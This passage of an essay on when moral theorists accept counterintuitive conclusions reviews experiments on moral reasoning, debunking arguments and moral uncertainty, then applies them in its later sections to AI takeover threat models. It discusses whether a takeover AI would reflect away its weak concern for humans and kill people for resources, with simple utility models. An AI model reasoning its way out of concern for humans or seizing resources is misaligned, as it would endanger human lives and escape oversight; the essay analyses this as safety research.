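|---|---|
| Change in moral view, in either direction | 0.26 more |
| Reliance on deliberation | 0.58 greater increase |
| Reliance on intuition | 0.23 greater decrease |
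| Confidence in the judgment | 0.34 greater increase |

Students who took the course were also more likely to cross the midpoint of the scale, for instance from thinking an action acceptable to thinking it wrong. Their views changed most on eating meat and buying luxuries, and hardly at all on abortion.

Oktar and colleagues also found that students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, especially if they had relied on it heavily at the start. Relying more on deliberation predicted greater confidence, but not a change of view.

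The online participants in the first two studies trusted a judgment that seemed obvious and dropped the principle. The Princeton students instead changed their views most when they stopped trusting what seemed obvious, much as Tooley and Singer discounted the common reaction to infanticide before rejecting the verdict it supports. The setting may explain part of the difference, since the online participants had little reason to doubt their reactions, while the students spent months reading arguments for and against common moral views.

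The opposition is less sharp than it looks, because an intuition can be about a whole class of actions and not just a single case. One example is a student's view that buying luxuries is fine. Singer's essay challenges that view with the case of the drowning child, so a student persuaded by the essay gives up a general view because of a judgment about one case. Her answers would show less reliance on intuition about luxuries, even if a stronger intuition about the child had changed her mind. The study also measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so it does not show that students moved towards the conclusions of any one theory.

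The correlation also doesn't show that distrusting intuition caused anyone to change their mind. A student might be convinced by an argument about meat and only afterwards describe her old view as a gut feeling. Or more attentive students might have changed in both ways. Oktar and colleagues tested this more directly by having half the students in the course spend part of their weekly discussions on how intuition can bias people. These discussions made almost no difference, either because they did not work or because the study was too small to detect an effect.

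The link was also weak on average. A student's view changed by about 0.04 points more for each point that their reliance on intuition fell. Given the course's 0.23-point effect on reliance on intuition, this link would account for only about 0.01 points of the 0.26-point difference between the groups. This rough calculation may understate the effect on the few students who began by relying heavily on intuition and ended by almost ignoring it, but most of the extra change in the course group remains unexplained.

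The two groups started with similar moral views and similar scores on measures such as open-mindedness, but the students had chosen whether to take the course. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) by assigning 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to material on either eating meat or charitable giving. Students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for fifty minutes.

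Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The researchers also collected campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent among the others. This is much better evidence that teaching can change both moral views and conduct. The change in conduct is notable because professional ethicists behave much like other professors. But the study does not show whether students changed their minds because of a principle, a vivid case or distrust of an old habit.

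People persuaded by Singer's reasoning to give to charity may also give less than it requires. *Moral decision-making* (Schönegger, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the population ethics experiment, reports that moral arguments increased donations, but that making the arguments more demanding did not increase donations further.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers hold their principles more firmly than other people. They gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral scenarios, including the switch and footbridge cases, in different orders. Later they asked the philosophers about related general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end can be worse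 than causing the same harm as a side effect.

The order of the scenarios changed the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts and substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed. Someone who reads the footbridge case first, for example, may judge the switch case more harshly to stay consistent, and then see less need for a principle that distinguishes the two.

These philosophers were adjusting a principle to fit their judgments about cases, as reflective equilibrium allows. But their judgments depended partly on the morally irrelevant order of the cases, and a different order would have led some of them to a different principle. Similarly, in the computer model by Beisbart and colleagues, an agent could settle on either of two theories depending on a random choice. The result also supports Smart's case for distrusting reactions to examples, but not his confidence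 in principles, since the order affected those too.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of each case. This did not reduce the order effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. However, the average philosopher who answers a question about double effect has not built a theory on it, so these results are weak evidence about someone who has.

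### Reflection by someone committed to a theory

People in all these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds. An online participant who revokes the total view loses nothing she has worked for, and a student who decides that eating meat is wrong need not say which general theory makes it wrong. Kagan, by contrast, wrote a book to defend a principle and could not drop it without giving up the explanations that depend on it, so he may be much less willing than an online participant to give it up because of a case. People may also become committed to a theory because its bad implications never troubled them much, in which case years of reflection would have little further effect.

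To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find people before they adopted a theory, record how strongly they held both its principles and the judgments that conflicted with it, and question them again over many years. None of these experiments did that. The longest lasted a semester, and it did not ask students to adopt a system and revise their other beliefs to fit it.

The published work of individual philosophers covers longer periods than the experiments do, and it shows changes in both directions. Smart came to take his reaction to the sheriff case more seriously, while Parfit became less willing to reject an argument because its conclusion was implausible.

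## Which intuitions were given up, and how readily

The philosophers in the earlier cases gave up different intuitions for different reasons, and some found it much harder than others. The table compares the cases. Its second column mostly contains philosophers' own impressions, because surveys cover few of these judgments.

| Intuition | How widely held | Ground for dismissing it | Who accepted the conclusion | Who amended or softened the theory | Change in conduct |
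|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vast drab population is worse than a smaller, very happy one | Most philosophers; public opinion unclear | We misjudge large numbers and barely good lives | Huemer, Tännsjö | Parfit | None; nobody faces the choice |
| Killing a newborn is terribly wrong | Almost everyone | Instinct, taboo, religious tradition | Tooley, Singer | McMahan, in part | None known |
| We may keep most of our income | Most people | Distance and numbers distort our reactions | Singer, Kagan, Unger | Murphy, Norcross | Singer gives away about a third of his income |
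| A sheriff must not frame an innocent man to save more lives | Most people | Childhood training; rival theories fare no better | Smart, Hare (for an archangel) | Hooker | None; Smart hoped never to face the choice |
| We may lie to a murderer to protect a friend | Nearly everyone | None offered | Kant | Korsgaard, Wood | None known |
| A very happy life does not harm the person who lives it | Nearly everyone | Optimism and other biases | Benatar | Draper, Harman | None known |
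| Humanity should not make way for happier beings | Almost everyone | Prejudice in favour of our own species | Shiller, Tännsjö | Bostrom | None; nobody can do it yet |

In every row except Kant's, someone who accepted the conclusion tried to explain the intuition away. The only clear change in conduct concerns money.

"Readily" could refer to how much a philosopher minded giving up the intuition, or to how much argument it took. Benatar had little resistance to overcome, Smart and Kagan found the intuitions they rejected compelling, and Parfit spent decades looking for a way to keep his.

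### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument gives us a reason to distrust an intuition but does not show that the intuition is false. A witness who stood too far away to read a number plate may still have guessed the number correctly, but we would not rely on her report.

Singer gave a general argument of this kind in 2005, drawing on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues. The scans showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered harming someone directly, as in the footbridge case, than when they considered harming someone less directly, such as by diverting a trolley. Singer argued that our ancestors lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, so they evolved an emotional aversion to pushing and hitting but not to pulling a switch. He saw no moral importance in whether a way of killing existed a million years ago, and concluded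 that we should push the man off the footbridge.

Singer kept the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He argued that evolution gave us little concern for humanity in general, so this judgment probably has a different source. He called it something like a rational intuition and compared it to Sidgwick's axiom that each person's good matters equally from the point of view of the universe.

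Some of the evidence has weakened since then. Singer cited a finding that people who would push take longer to answer, which suggested that they were using reasoning to override an emotion. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he describes as work in progress, Greene (2010) accepts that the original response times do not support this. He relies instead on a later experiment, in which a distracting task slowed down utilitarian answers but not the opposite ones. His theory also predicts that the distraction should change how many people gave each answer, but it did not.

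Berker, a philosopher, argued in 2009 that the brain scans make no difference to the moral argument. Emotions are not always less reliable than reasoning, and evolution presumably shaped our concern for numbers as well as our horror of pushing. Berker thought the best version of the argument was this:

1. The intuition against pushing responds to how personal the harm is.
2. How personal a harm is has no moral relevance.
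3. So we should give the intuition no weight.

The second premise is itself a moral intuition, and no brain scan supports it. A critic of utilitarianism can appeal to a different intuition and say that the utilitarian response ignores something morally relevant, such as that the man on the bridge is a separate person who gains nothing from the rescue. The dispute is then again about whose intuitions about moral relevance are right.

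Berker also doubts the first premise. Frances Kamm imagined a trolley heading for five people who are on a giant turntable. Someone can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but this will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, although it seems about as personal as pushing a man off a bridge. Singer had a counterexample to the main rival explanation, which is that we object to using a person as a means. In this case, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of a man lying on it will stop the trolley. Most people still think it would be right to divert the trolley, even though doing so uses the man as a means.

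Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise but thinks the science still matters. Research shows, for example, that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases. If we add the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, it follows that some of these decisions are unfair, and the research clearly helps support that conclusion. Greene thinks trolley experiments can contribute in the same way. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues found that people's judgments depend partly on whether the person acting uses his own muscles to push the victim, which hardly anyone would defend as morally important. Doubts about whether the plan would work explained only about a tenth of the difference between the switch and footbridge cases.

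This is a good reply to the claim that science can contribute nothing. But almost everyone already agrees that race should not affect jury verdicts, while critics of utilitarianism deny that people object only to the use of muscular force in the footbridge case. Greene's experiment is a reason to give the intuition less weight, but someone who also has a principled objection to killing the man can accept that and still refuse to push him.

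Kahane argues in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* that the experiments confused utilitarian answers with counterintuitive ones. In the footbridge case the utilitarian answer is also counterintuitive, so the extra effort may come from overriding an intuition rather than from utilitarianism. Kant's verdict about the murderer is a useful test because there the utilitarian answer, to lie, is the intuitive one. Kahane and colleagues asked eighteen people for their immediate judgments about a range of dilemmas, and counted an answer as intuitive if at least thirteen gave it. They then scanned other people's brains and found that differences in activity depended mostly on whether an answer was intuitive, not on whether it was utilitarian. This fits the table, in which Kant overrides an intuition at least as firmly as any utilitarian does.

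Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, still holds that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. He argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts were reliable about problems unlike any that we, our ancestors or our culture have faced. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is such a problem. But our principles also come from familiar cases. Everyone who has found "more well-being is better" obvious was thinking of populations far smaller than Parfit's, so the principle may fail at that scale too.

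### Huemer's method for sorting intuitions

Huemer defends a method he calls revisionary intuitionism. He thinks all moral knowledge rests on intuitions, but that culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort many of them. He would rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together rather than on any single one, however strong. He distrusts intuitions that favour our own society's customs, behaviour that helps us reproduce, or our own interests. The belief that we may keep most of our income looks suspicious for the last reason, since anyone who gave it up would owe a great deal of money.

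The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that this kind of sorting cannot work. If most of our moral judgments come from a source that has nothing to do with truth, then testing some of them against others only checks unreliable judgments with unreliable judgments. Huemer answers with the example of a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two give the same license plate number for the getaway car, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number two of them agree on is probably right, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. This reply works only if the witnesses are independent, and our moral intuitions may agree because one culture or one evolutionary history produced them all.

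Huemer argues that intuitions about particular cases, and about everyday rules such as the rule against adultery, are the most open to emotional and cultural bias. Very abstract intuitions are less open to it, but people tend to accept a general claim after thinking only of typical examples. One such claim is that if one event causes another, the second would not have happened without the first. This seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet kills him. That bullet caused his death, but without it the other bullet would have killed him.

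He most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how judgments can fit together without calling anything in particular good or bad. Two examples are that "better than" is transitive and that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. He uses the second to question the common view that we may not harm one person to give someone else a slightly larger benefit. Suppose one act costs Ann 1 unit and gives Bob 2, while another costs Bob 1 and gives Ann 2. On the common view, each act may be wrong. Yet if someone does both, Ann and Bob each end up 1 unit better off, and it is hard to see why that would be wrong.

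A defender of the common view can say that each act is wrong only if the other does not make up for it, and Huemer leaves the question open. His list of formal intuitions is also less neutral than it sounds. It includes the principle that adding something valuable to a world without making anything in it worse makes the world better, which is very close to the disputed addition premise in the argument for the repugnant conclusion.

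Huemer's method also requires moral truths that are independent of our attitudes. Without them, he says, we could not call an attitude a bias that leads us away from the truth. Someone who thinks morality consists of her own attitudes, made consistent, has reason to make only modest changes to them.

In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) is more reluctant to let a theory overrule an intuition. He notes that people accept physics overturning beliefs that seemed obvious because physical theories make successful predictions and give us control over nature. No moral theory has comparable support, and philosophers do not even agree on what would count as support. McMahan concludes that no current moral theory is well enough established to require us to give up a compelling intuition. He adds that philosophers who deny intuitions any authority, including Singer, often build their own arguments on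 common intuitions, though he admits that this observation about them does not defend intuition itself.

### Whether ethicists use intuitions as evidence

McMahan and Huemer disagree about how much an intuition should count, but both assume that it counts for something. Herok denies that ethicists ever take the fact that a claim seems true as a reason to believe it. If they did, he argues, they would not reach so many counterintuitive conclusions. He lists philosophers who have argued that beliefs do not exist, that rocks and chairs do not exist, and that motion is impossible.

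A defender of the usual view can say that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence but sometimes override them. Herok examines eight versions of this reply. One is that philosophers first remove the biased intuitions and rely on the rest. He objects that nobody can tell which intuitions are biased without already knowing the right answers, and philosophers who knew those would no longer need intuitions. But we can have a reason to distrust a source before we know the truth, as with the distant witness. Herok's objection is still fair against a utilitarian who calls an intuition biased only because it conflicts with utilitarianism.

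Another version is that philosophers override intuitions to reach reflective equilibrium. Herok complains that this method is too vague to test. Its defenders disagree about whether case judgments should count for more than principles, whether the inputs have to be intuitive, and whether the method describes a philosopher's private thinking or her published work. Singer does not object to a version of the method wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it would be nearly empty, since almost any way of doing ethics would fit it.

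Herok nevertheless proposes a test. Studies have found that people in China are less likely than Americans and Europeans to approve of diverting the trolley in the switch case. He says that if philosophers treated the intuitiveness of that judgment as evidence, such findings should have alarmed them, and they would long ago have started running their own surveys. Most kept discussing reasons for and against the judgment. This is some evidence for his view, although philosophers might also ignore surveys because they trust their own intuitions more than other people's.

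The two accounts can describe the same texts. When Tooley changed his theory of rights to protect people who are asleep, he treated "killing a sleeping person is wrong" as a claim his theory had to fit. On the reflective-equilibrium account, this was a considered judgment that outweighed his first formulation. Herok would say that Tooley simply used the claim as a premise, because he and his readers already accepted it. Herok's article *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* (2023) allows that the contents of intuitions commonly serve as starting premises.

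That concession removes much of the disagreement. Reflective equilibrium needs judgments that a person is willing to start from and to revise, but it need not treat a feeling of obviousness as evidence. The agents in Beisbart and colleagues' computer model, for example, have commitments but no feelings. Herok may be right that philosophers rarely cite the feeling as a reason, but "never" is too strong. Smart wrote that he sometimes felt he should test his principle by his reactions to cases, and Huemer says that widely shared intuitions with no obvious bias have evidential value.

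Herok's view also doesn't explain why philosophers gave up some judgments and not others. If they were free to dismiss any intuition they liked, Tooley would have had no reason to protect sleeping people. The reflective-equilibrium account explains this better, since protecting newborns too would have required him to give up his main principle.

### Who gets into the sample

Herok's list of strange conclusions has the same weakness as the table above, because both consist mainly of views that became famous. A paper arguing that we may kill some newborns attracts replies for fifty years, while one defending the opposite view gets noticed only if its argument is unusual. A philosopher who adds an exception to her theory may mention it only in a footnote.

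Bullet-biting could seem much more common than it was if later writers are more likely to remember the theorists who did it. Suppose a hundred theorists each face a strong counterexample, and twenty accept their theory's counterintuitive verdict while eighty amend their theories. If later writers remember half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will remember ten theorists who bit the bullet and eight who didn't. Bullet-biters would then appear to be the majority, although they were only a fifth of the theorists.

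Philosophers' impressions of their field may not correct for this. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) asked philosophers to predict how their colleagues would answer a survey, and found that the predictions were quite inaccurate.

People's intuitions also affect which theory they choose. Someone who feels little horror at the surgeon's case has one less reason to reject utilitarianism, so they are more likely to become a utilitarian. This could explain why consequentialists are more willing to push the man off the footbridge, even if adopting a theory never changed anyone's mind about a case. People who find a theory's implications unbearable may abandon it or never adopt it, and then nobody counts them as theorists who refused to accept those implications.

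An unbiased count would have to start with people who faced a conflict, before anyone knew how they would resolve it. A researcher could take every article in a set of journals that proposed a moral principle over, say, twenty years, find the main counterexample to each principle, and follow the authors' later work. She would record whether each author accepted the principle's verdict on the counterexample, amended the principle, abandoned it or never replied. She would also need to include papers that journals rejected, and to find out how strongly the authors first held the contrary intuition, which is rarely clear from published articles. Interviewing graduate students before they settle on a theory would help with both problems.

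*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, is the nearest thing to a count of which intuitions philosophers have given up. It covered 1,785 philosophers and 100 questions, and it includes people who have never published on the footbridge case. However, it records only which answers philosophers accept, not which they accepted reluctantly or what they changed in their theories to avoid other answers.

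### Deciding where to stop

Some people who find a theory persuasive decide in advance not to accept everything it implies. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, described a "train to crazy town", where each stop is a stranger conclusion reached by the same kind of reasoning. A person might begin with helping the poor as effectively as possible, then go on to the view that the distant future matters more than anything happening now. People get off at different stops, often without being able to say what is wrong with the next conclusion.

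Refusing to follow an argument past a certain point need not be arbitrary, because there is a reason to trust its later conclusions less. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90 percent likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 35 percent chance of being sound. This does not apply to the thirty-one rounds that lead to the repugnant conclusion, because they use the same few premises each time. For someone who is sure of those premises, the number of rounds is no reason to doubt the conclusion.

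Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gave another reason in a 2022 essay on the perils of maximization. Someone who maximizes one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, so even a small mistake about what matters can do great damage. He recommended moderation and respect for a range of ordinary values.

A simple model shows when moderation is worthwhile. Suppose Anna has 100 units of effort to divide between two goods, and the value of each good is the square root of the effort she puts into it, so each extra unit adds less value than the last. Her theory says that only the first good matters.

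| What Anna does | Value if her theory is right | Value if both goods matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Puts everything into the first good | 10 | 10 |
| Divides her effort equally | 7.1 | 14.1 |

By dividing her effort, she loses 2.9 if the theory is right and gains 4.1 if it is wrong. Dividing it is therefore better on average unless she is more than about 59 percent sure of the theory. The case for moderation would be much weaker if effort did not have diminishing returns.

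This is a simple example of deciding under moral uncertainty. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord developed a general approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Roughly, a person works out how good or bad an act is according to each theory, multiplies each value by the probability she gives that theory, and adds up the results. Even a theory she thinks unlikely therefore has some influence on what she does.

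In the earlier figures for Singer's haemophilia case, replacing the boy with a healthy child raised total happiness by 20 units. Suppose a second theory counts killing him as a loss of 500. For a person who is 80 percent confident in the total view and 20 percent confident in the second theory, the expected value of killing him is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 500, or −84, so she should not do it. She should refuse even if she gives the second theory only a 4 percent chance of being true. She can therefore think that Singer's argument is probably sound and still not act on it.

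The method needs a common scale for the two theories, and it is not obvious why a violated right should equal 500 units of happiness. It can also let an unlikely theory decide what to do. If a killing were worth a million units on the total view, a person who thought that view only 1 percent likely would count 10,000 units in favour of the killing and 495 against it. The method would then require her to kill someone because of a theory she is almost certain is false.

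Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested a different procedure to prevent this. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote on what she should do. Delegates with 1 percent of the seats cannot outvote the rest by claiming that the stakes are enormous, but they can trade their votes on matters they care little about for a concession on the one they care about most.

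## Whether an AI's weak concern for humans would be overridden in the same way

An AI with a weak concern for humans might leave us a tiny share of its resources and use the rest for its main goal. This would resemble Bostrom and Ord's parliament, in which a theory with few seats still has some influence. But if the AI reflected on its values and tried to make them coherent, it might discard the concern, much as Singer discounted the common reaction to infanticide. AI safety researchers argued about this in 2023 in the comments on an essay by Nate Soares, and the dispute has continued since.

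### The 2023 exchange

In "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the wish for all kinds of beings to flourish is part of the human inheritance, and that an AI would not come to share it just by being intelligent. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, did not dispute that. But he thought Soares and Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were also claiming that an AI that took over would care so little about humans that it would kill us all for our atoms, and he objected to that claim.

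By "kindness" Christiano meant caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and helping them get what they want. He measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on this. He thought that humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of theirs. An AI that spent a trillionth might keep only digital copies of us, but at a billionth he saw no need for anyone to die. He gave several reasons to expect at least that much:

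- Humans are the only example we have of intelligent minds, and they are kind to this degree.
- Kindness on such a small scale costs almost nothing, so neither evolution nor training has much tendency to remove it.
- A mind with many messy preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind.
- AI systems learn by imitating humans, and their training rewards them for seeming kind.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, because an AI could care slightly about humans and kill them anyway in a conflict. He also found one opposing argument compelling, which is that an AI's kindness would eventually disappear if it were a serious handicap in training. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, whereas evolution shaped our kindness before we were very intelligent.

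Soares agreed that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way. But he thought that most ways of satisfying human preferences would go badly. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers would survive. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted, and that we would not spend even a millionth of our resources on satisfying the aliens if we saw something similar to do that we thought was better.

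Christiano replied that ordinary people try something else when they see that others hate their help. He thought some utilitarians might "help" humans in a way that most humans would find as bad as murder, but that this was unusual. The exchange led Soares to take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit its own preferences.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the objection closest to bullet-biting. He thought it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would have something like kindness, but he expected the concept to break down as the AI grew more powerful and reflected on it. He thought that after enough reflection, he himself might give no special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead.

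Christiano treated this as a prediction about humans, and he doubted that people with time to reflect would collectively stamp out 99 percent of their kindness to existing agents "in favor of utilitarian optimization". Habryka rejected that description of his view. He compared Christiano to someone from a pre-modern society who is surprised that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. People stopped sacrificing animals to the gods because they no longer thought there was anyone to receive the sacrifices, not because they found a better use for the animals. Habryka suspected that "existing", "agent" and "preference" were similarly confused concepts.

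This process differs from the one in the earlier cases. Smart knew what he was accepting when he agreed that the sheriff should frame an innocent man. Habryka's AI would not be accepting anything painful, because it would no longer understand its old concern in a way that applied to us. The comparison with gods is weak in one respect, because the gods turned out not to exist, while humans would still exist and would still object to being killed. The comparison works better for the idea of what a person wants, since someone may want both to smoke and to quit, and an AI would have to decide which want counts.

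Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sided with Christiano. He said he might, on reflection, want copies of himself shut down to free resources for something better, partly because he would agree to it. He would probably still want to keep alive people who did not agree, and he thought most humans would want the same. He added that people may make deals and commitments before they reflect, so a preference could shape the future even if they would have given it up on reflection.

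Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would see where its reflection was leading and steer it towards a result that was still kind. That seems right if the AI's kindness is strong, but a weak concern might have as little influence on how the AI reflects as on what it builds.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares argued later

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish two cases that people tend to confuse. An AI could have all human values but give them little weight, in which case humans would eventually get something they liked. Or it could have only a few fragments of human values, in which case they expect a bad result however much weight the fragments had.

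Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that preferences interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature would still, given the power, probably edit out parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Even "free people getting what they want" can be read in many ways. The AI might make the values of the 2020s permanent, or count all animals almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. They offer these only as illustrations, since they think an AI is unlikely to get even this far.

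In a footnote, they add that they mostly would not expect such a preference to survive once an AI started to reflect and modify itself. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page of the supplement, explains why. An AI might start with an impulse like curiosity, which is a rough guide to which information is worth having. Once it could calculate the value of information directly, it would no longer need the impulse and might remove it. They think seeds of kindness are also "liable to get ripped out". In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that an AI could undo its developers' progress on humane goals "in an afternoon" if it realised it would prefer other goals.

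### Evidence and weight

We can dismiss a piece of evidence as a mistake when the rest of the evidence points the other way, but a preference isn't a mistake just because other people want something else. If nine out of ten witnesses say a car was red and one says it was blue, we conclude that it was red, and the tenth report has no further effect. If the same ten people order dinner, and nine want pizza and one wants curry, we can order nine pizzas and a curry.

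Most of the bullet-biters in the earlier cases treated intuitions more as evidence, which can be mistaken, than as preferences. Singer thinks evolution explains our protective feelings about babies, so he sees no reason to give them even a small weight in proportion to their strength. Huemer similarly concludes that we misjudge large numbers, and he doesn't rate the larger population slightly lower to accommodate people who dislike it. An AI's concern for humans would be more like a preference. If the AI wants humans to survive, discovering that the wish came from an accident of training does not show that the wish is false, because wishes are not true or false.

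Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same distinction. They say that an AI would want to correct inaccurate predictions, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate ones. But an AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would see that wanting them leads to more of them, so it would approve of its goal. The same reasoning applies to an AI with a weak concern for humans. It would expect fewer humans to survive if it removed that concern, and would count that as worse by its present standards.

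This makes their prediction about kindness harder to defend. The comparison with curiosity supports that prediction only if the AI's kindness is a means to something else. An AI might have learned to be kind because its developers rewarded kindness, without valuing anyone's welfare for its own sake. Such an AI would have no use for kindness once it had all the power, but it would never have had a weak concern for humans.

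An AI can have coherent preferences and still have a weak concern for humans. In decision theory, an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Its trade-offs must therefore be consistent. Suppose an AI would give up three factories to save a village in one situation, but would destroy the same village to gain two factories in another. Someone could offer it a series of trades that left it worse off, so it has reason to decide how many factories the village is worth and apply that number in both situations. The number does not have to be zero. A utility function that gives 99.9999 percent of its weight to factories and the rest to humans is as coherent as one that gives all its weight to factories.

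The process of becoming coherent is riskier than the end state. An AI might show concern for humans when it is talking to someone but not when it is planning a mine. To become coherent, it could apply that concern everywhere or nowhere, and utility theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### If the AI believes in moral truth

An AI's concern for humans loses the protection it has as a preference if the AI treats its own values as evidence about what is really good. Developers might encourage this by training the AI to do what is right, and not just what it or its users want. The AI could then use a debunking argument against its concern for humans. The people who trained it wanted to stay alive, so they would have given it that concern whether or not human survival was important.

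The same argument would count against the AI's main goal, which came from the same training. To apply the argument only to its concern for humans, the AI would need an independent reason to trust its other values, much as Singer needed a reason to trust his judgment about numbers. On Huemer's account, people who don't believe in independent moral truths have less reason to make large revisions to their moral views, and the same would be true of an AI.

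Rejecting moral truth would not fully protect an AI's concern for humans, because some people who reject moral truth still bite bullets. They choose the values they want to live by, and may prefer simple or impartial ones to a mixture that matches all their feelings. Such a person can call her greater concern for her neighbours a bias, meaning that it conflicts with the kind of person she wants to be. An AI could dismiss its concern for existing humans in the same way if it strongly preferred to be impartial.

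Belief in moral truth could also help humans if the AI was uncertain what that truth was. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but he thinks we could and should aim to design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Suppose an AI thought there was only a 1 percent chance that killing all humans would destroy a millionth as much value as everything it could ever achieve. The expected loss from killing them would be one 100-millionth of that total, so the AI would have reason to spare them if doing so meant giving up less than that.

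### How much a small weight buys

Whether a concern that survives reflection would save anyone depends on its weight and on how the AI values additional resources. Let *x* be the share of all resources that humans get and *e* the weight of the AI's concern for them, so its main goal has weight 1 − *e*.

If twice the resources are always twice as good for either purpose, the AI maximizes

(1 − *e*)(1 − *x*) + *ex*.

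Moving one unit of resources to humans gains *e* and loses 1 − *e*. When the weight *e* is below one half, every such transfer is a net loss, so *x* is 0 and humans get nothing, whether *e* is 49 percent or zero.

If extra resources matter less the more there already are, the AI might instead maximize

(1 − *e*) log(1 − *x*) + *e* log *x*.

The best choice is the point where moving slightly more resources to humans would gain as much as it lost. This happens when *e*/*x* = (1 − *e*)/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *e*. So an AI with a concern of one millionth would spend a millionth of its resources on humans, as Christiano supposed.

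People's needs may also have a limit. Suppose a share *k* is enough for humans to live well and anything beyond that adds nothing, while the main goal remains linear. If the AI meets those needs in full, it gains *e* and loses (1 − *e*)*k*. It therefore spares humans if *e* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is almost *k* when *k* is small.

The table shows what these results imply for a concern of one millionth and needs that take one billionth of resources to meet. It includes a fourth case, in which only the value of helping humans diminishes.

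| Value of more resources for the main goal | Value of more resources for humans | Share humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0 |
| Diminishing | Diminishing | One millionth |
| Constant | Diminishing | About one millionth |
| Constant | Constant until needs are met, then none | One billionth |

An AI can want every further galaxy as much as the first and still spare humans, if the first small amount of resources it devotes to them does most of the good. The last two rows show this, contrary to one critic of Greenblatt, who argued that small concerns matter only if an AI also cares less and less about additional galaxies.

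How small *k* might be depends partly on engineering. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that sparing humans would mainly delay the AI's industrial expansion while it built shelters or avoided boiling the oceans. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Such a delay would probably forfeit well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital versions might reduce the loss to about a trillionth, though he counts this as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection.

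These estimates assume a patient AI. If the AI valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its main goal by about 0.4 percent, and a concern for humans weighted at one millionth would be far too weak to outweigh that loss. Greenblatt notes that an AI this impatient would also have less reason to take over, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it succeeded.

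A more basic difficulty is that *e* is a share of the total, whereas an AI's concern might be for a fixed amount. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, as many as it would gain by using 8 million stars. The reader inferred that this AI would give up a small fraction of the reachable universe to avoid killing us.

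That depends on how small the fraction is. Suppose the AI can reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. A billionth of those resources is one galaxy, worth 100 trillion points, so the AI would kill everyone to avoid losing it. It would spare humans only if doing so took less than about one part in 12 trillion of those resources, which is below even Greenblatt's figure for digital copies. Greenblatt has acknowledged this in discussion. He thinks an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare humans. By caring, he means a willingness to make small sacrifices however rich one becomes. Many humans seem to care in this way, since few would kill a planet of aliens for one more galaxy.

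### When an AI would pay for simplicity

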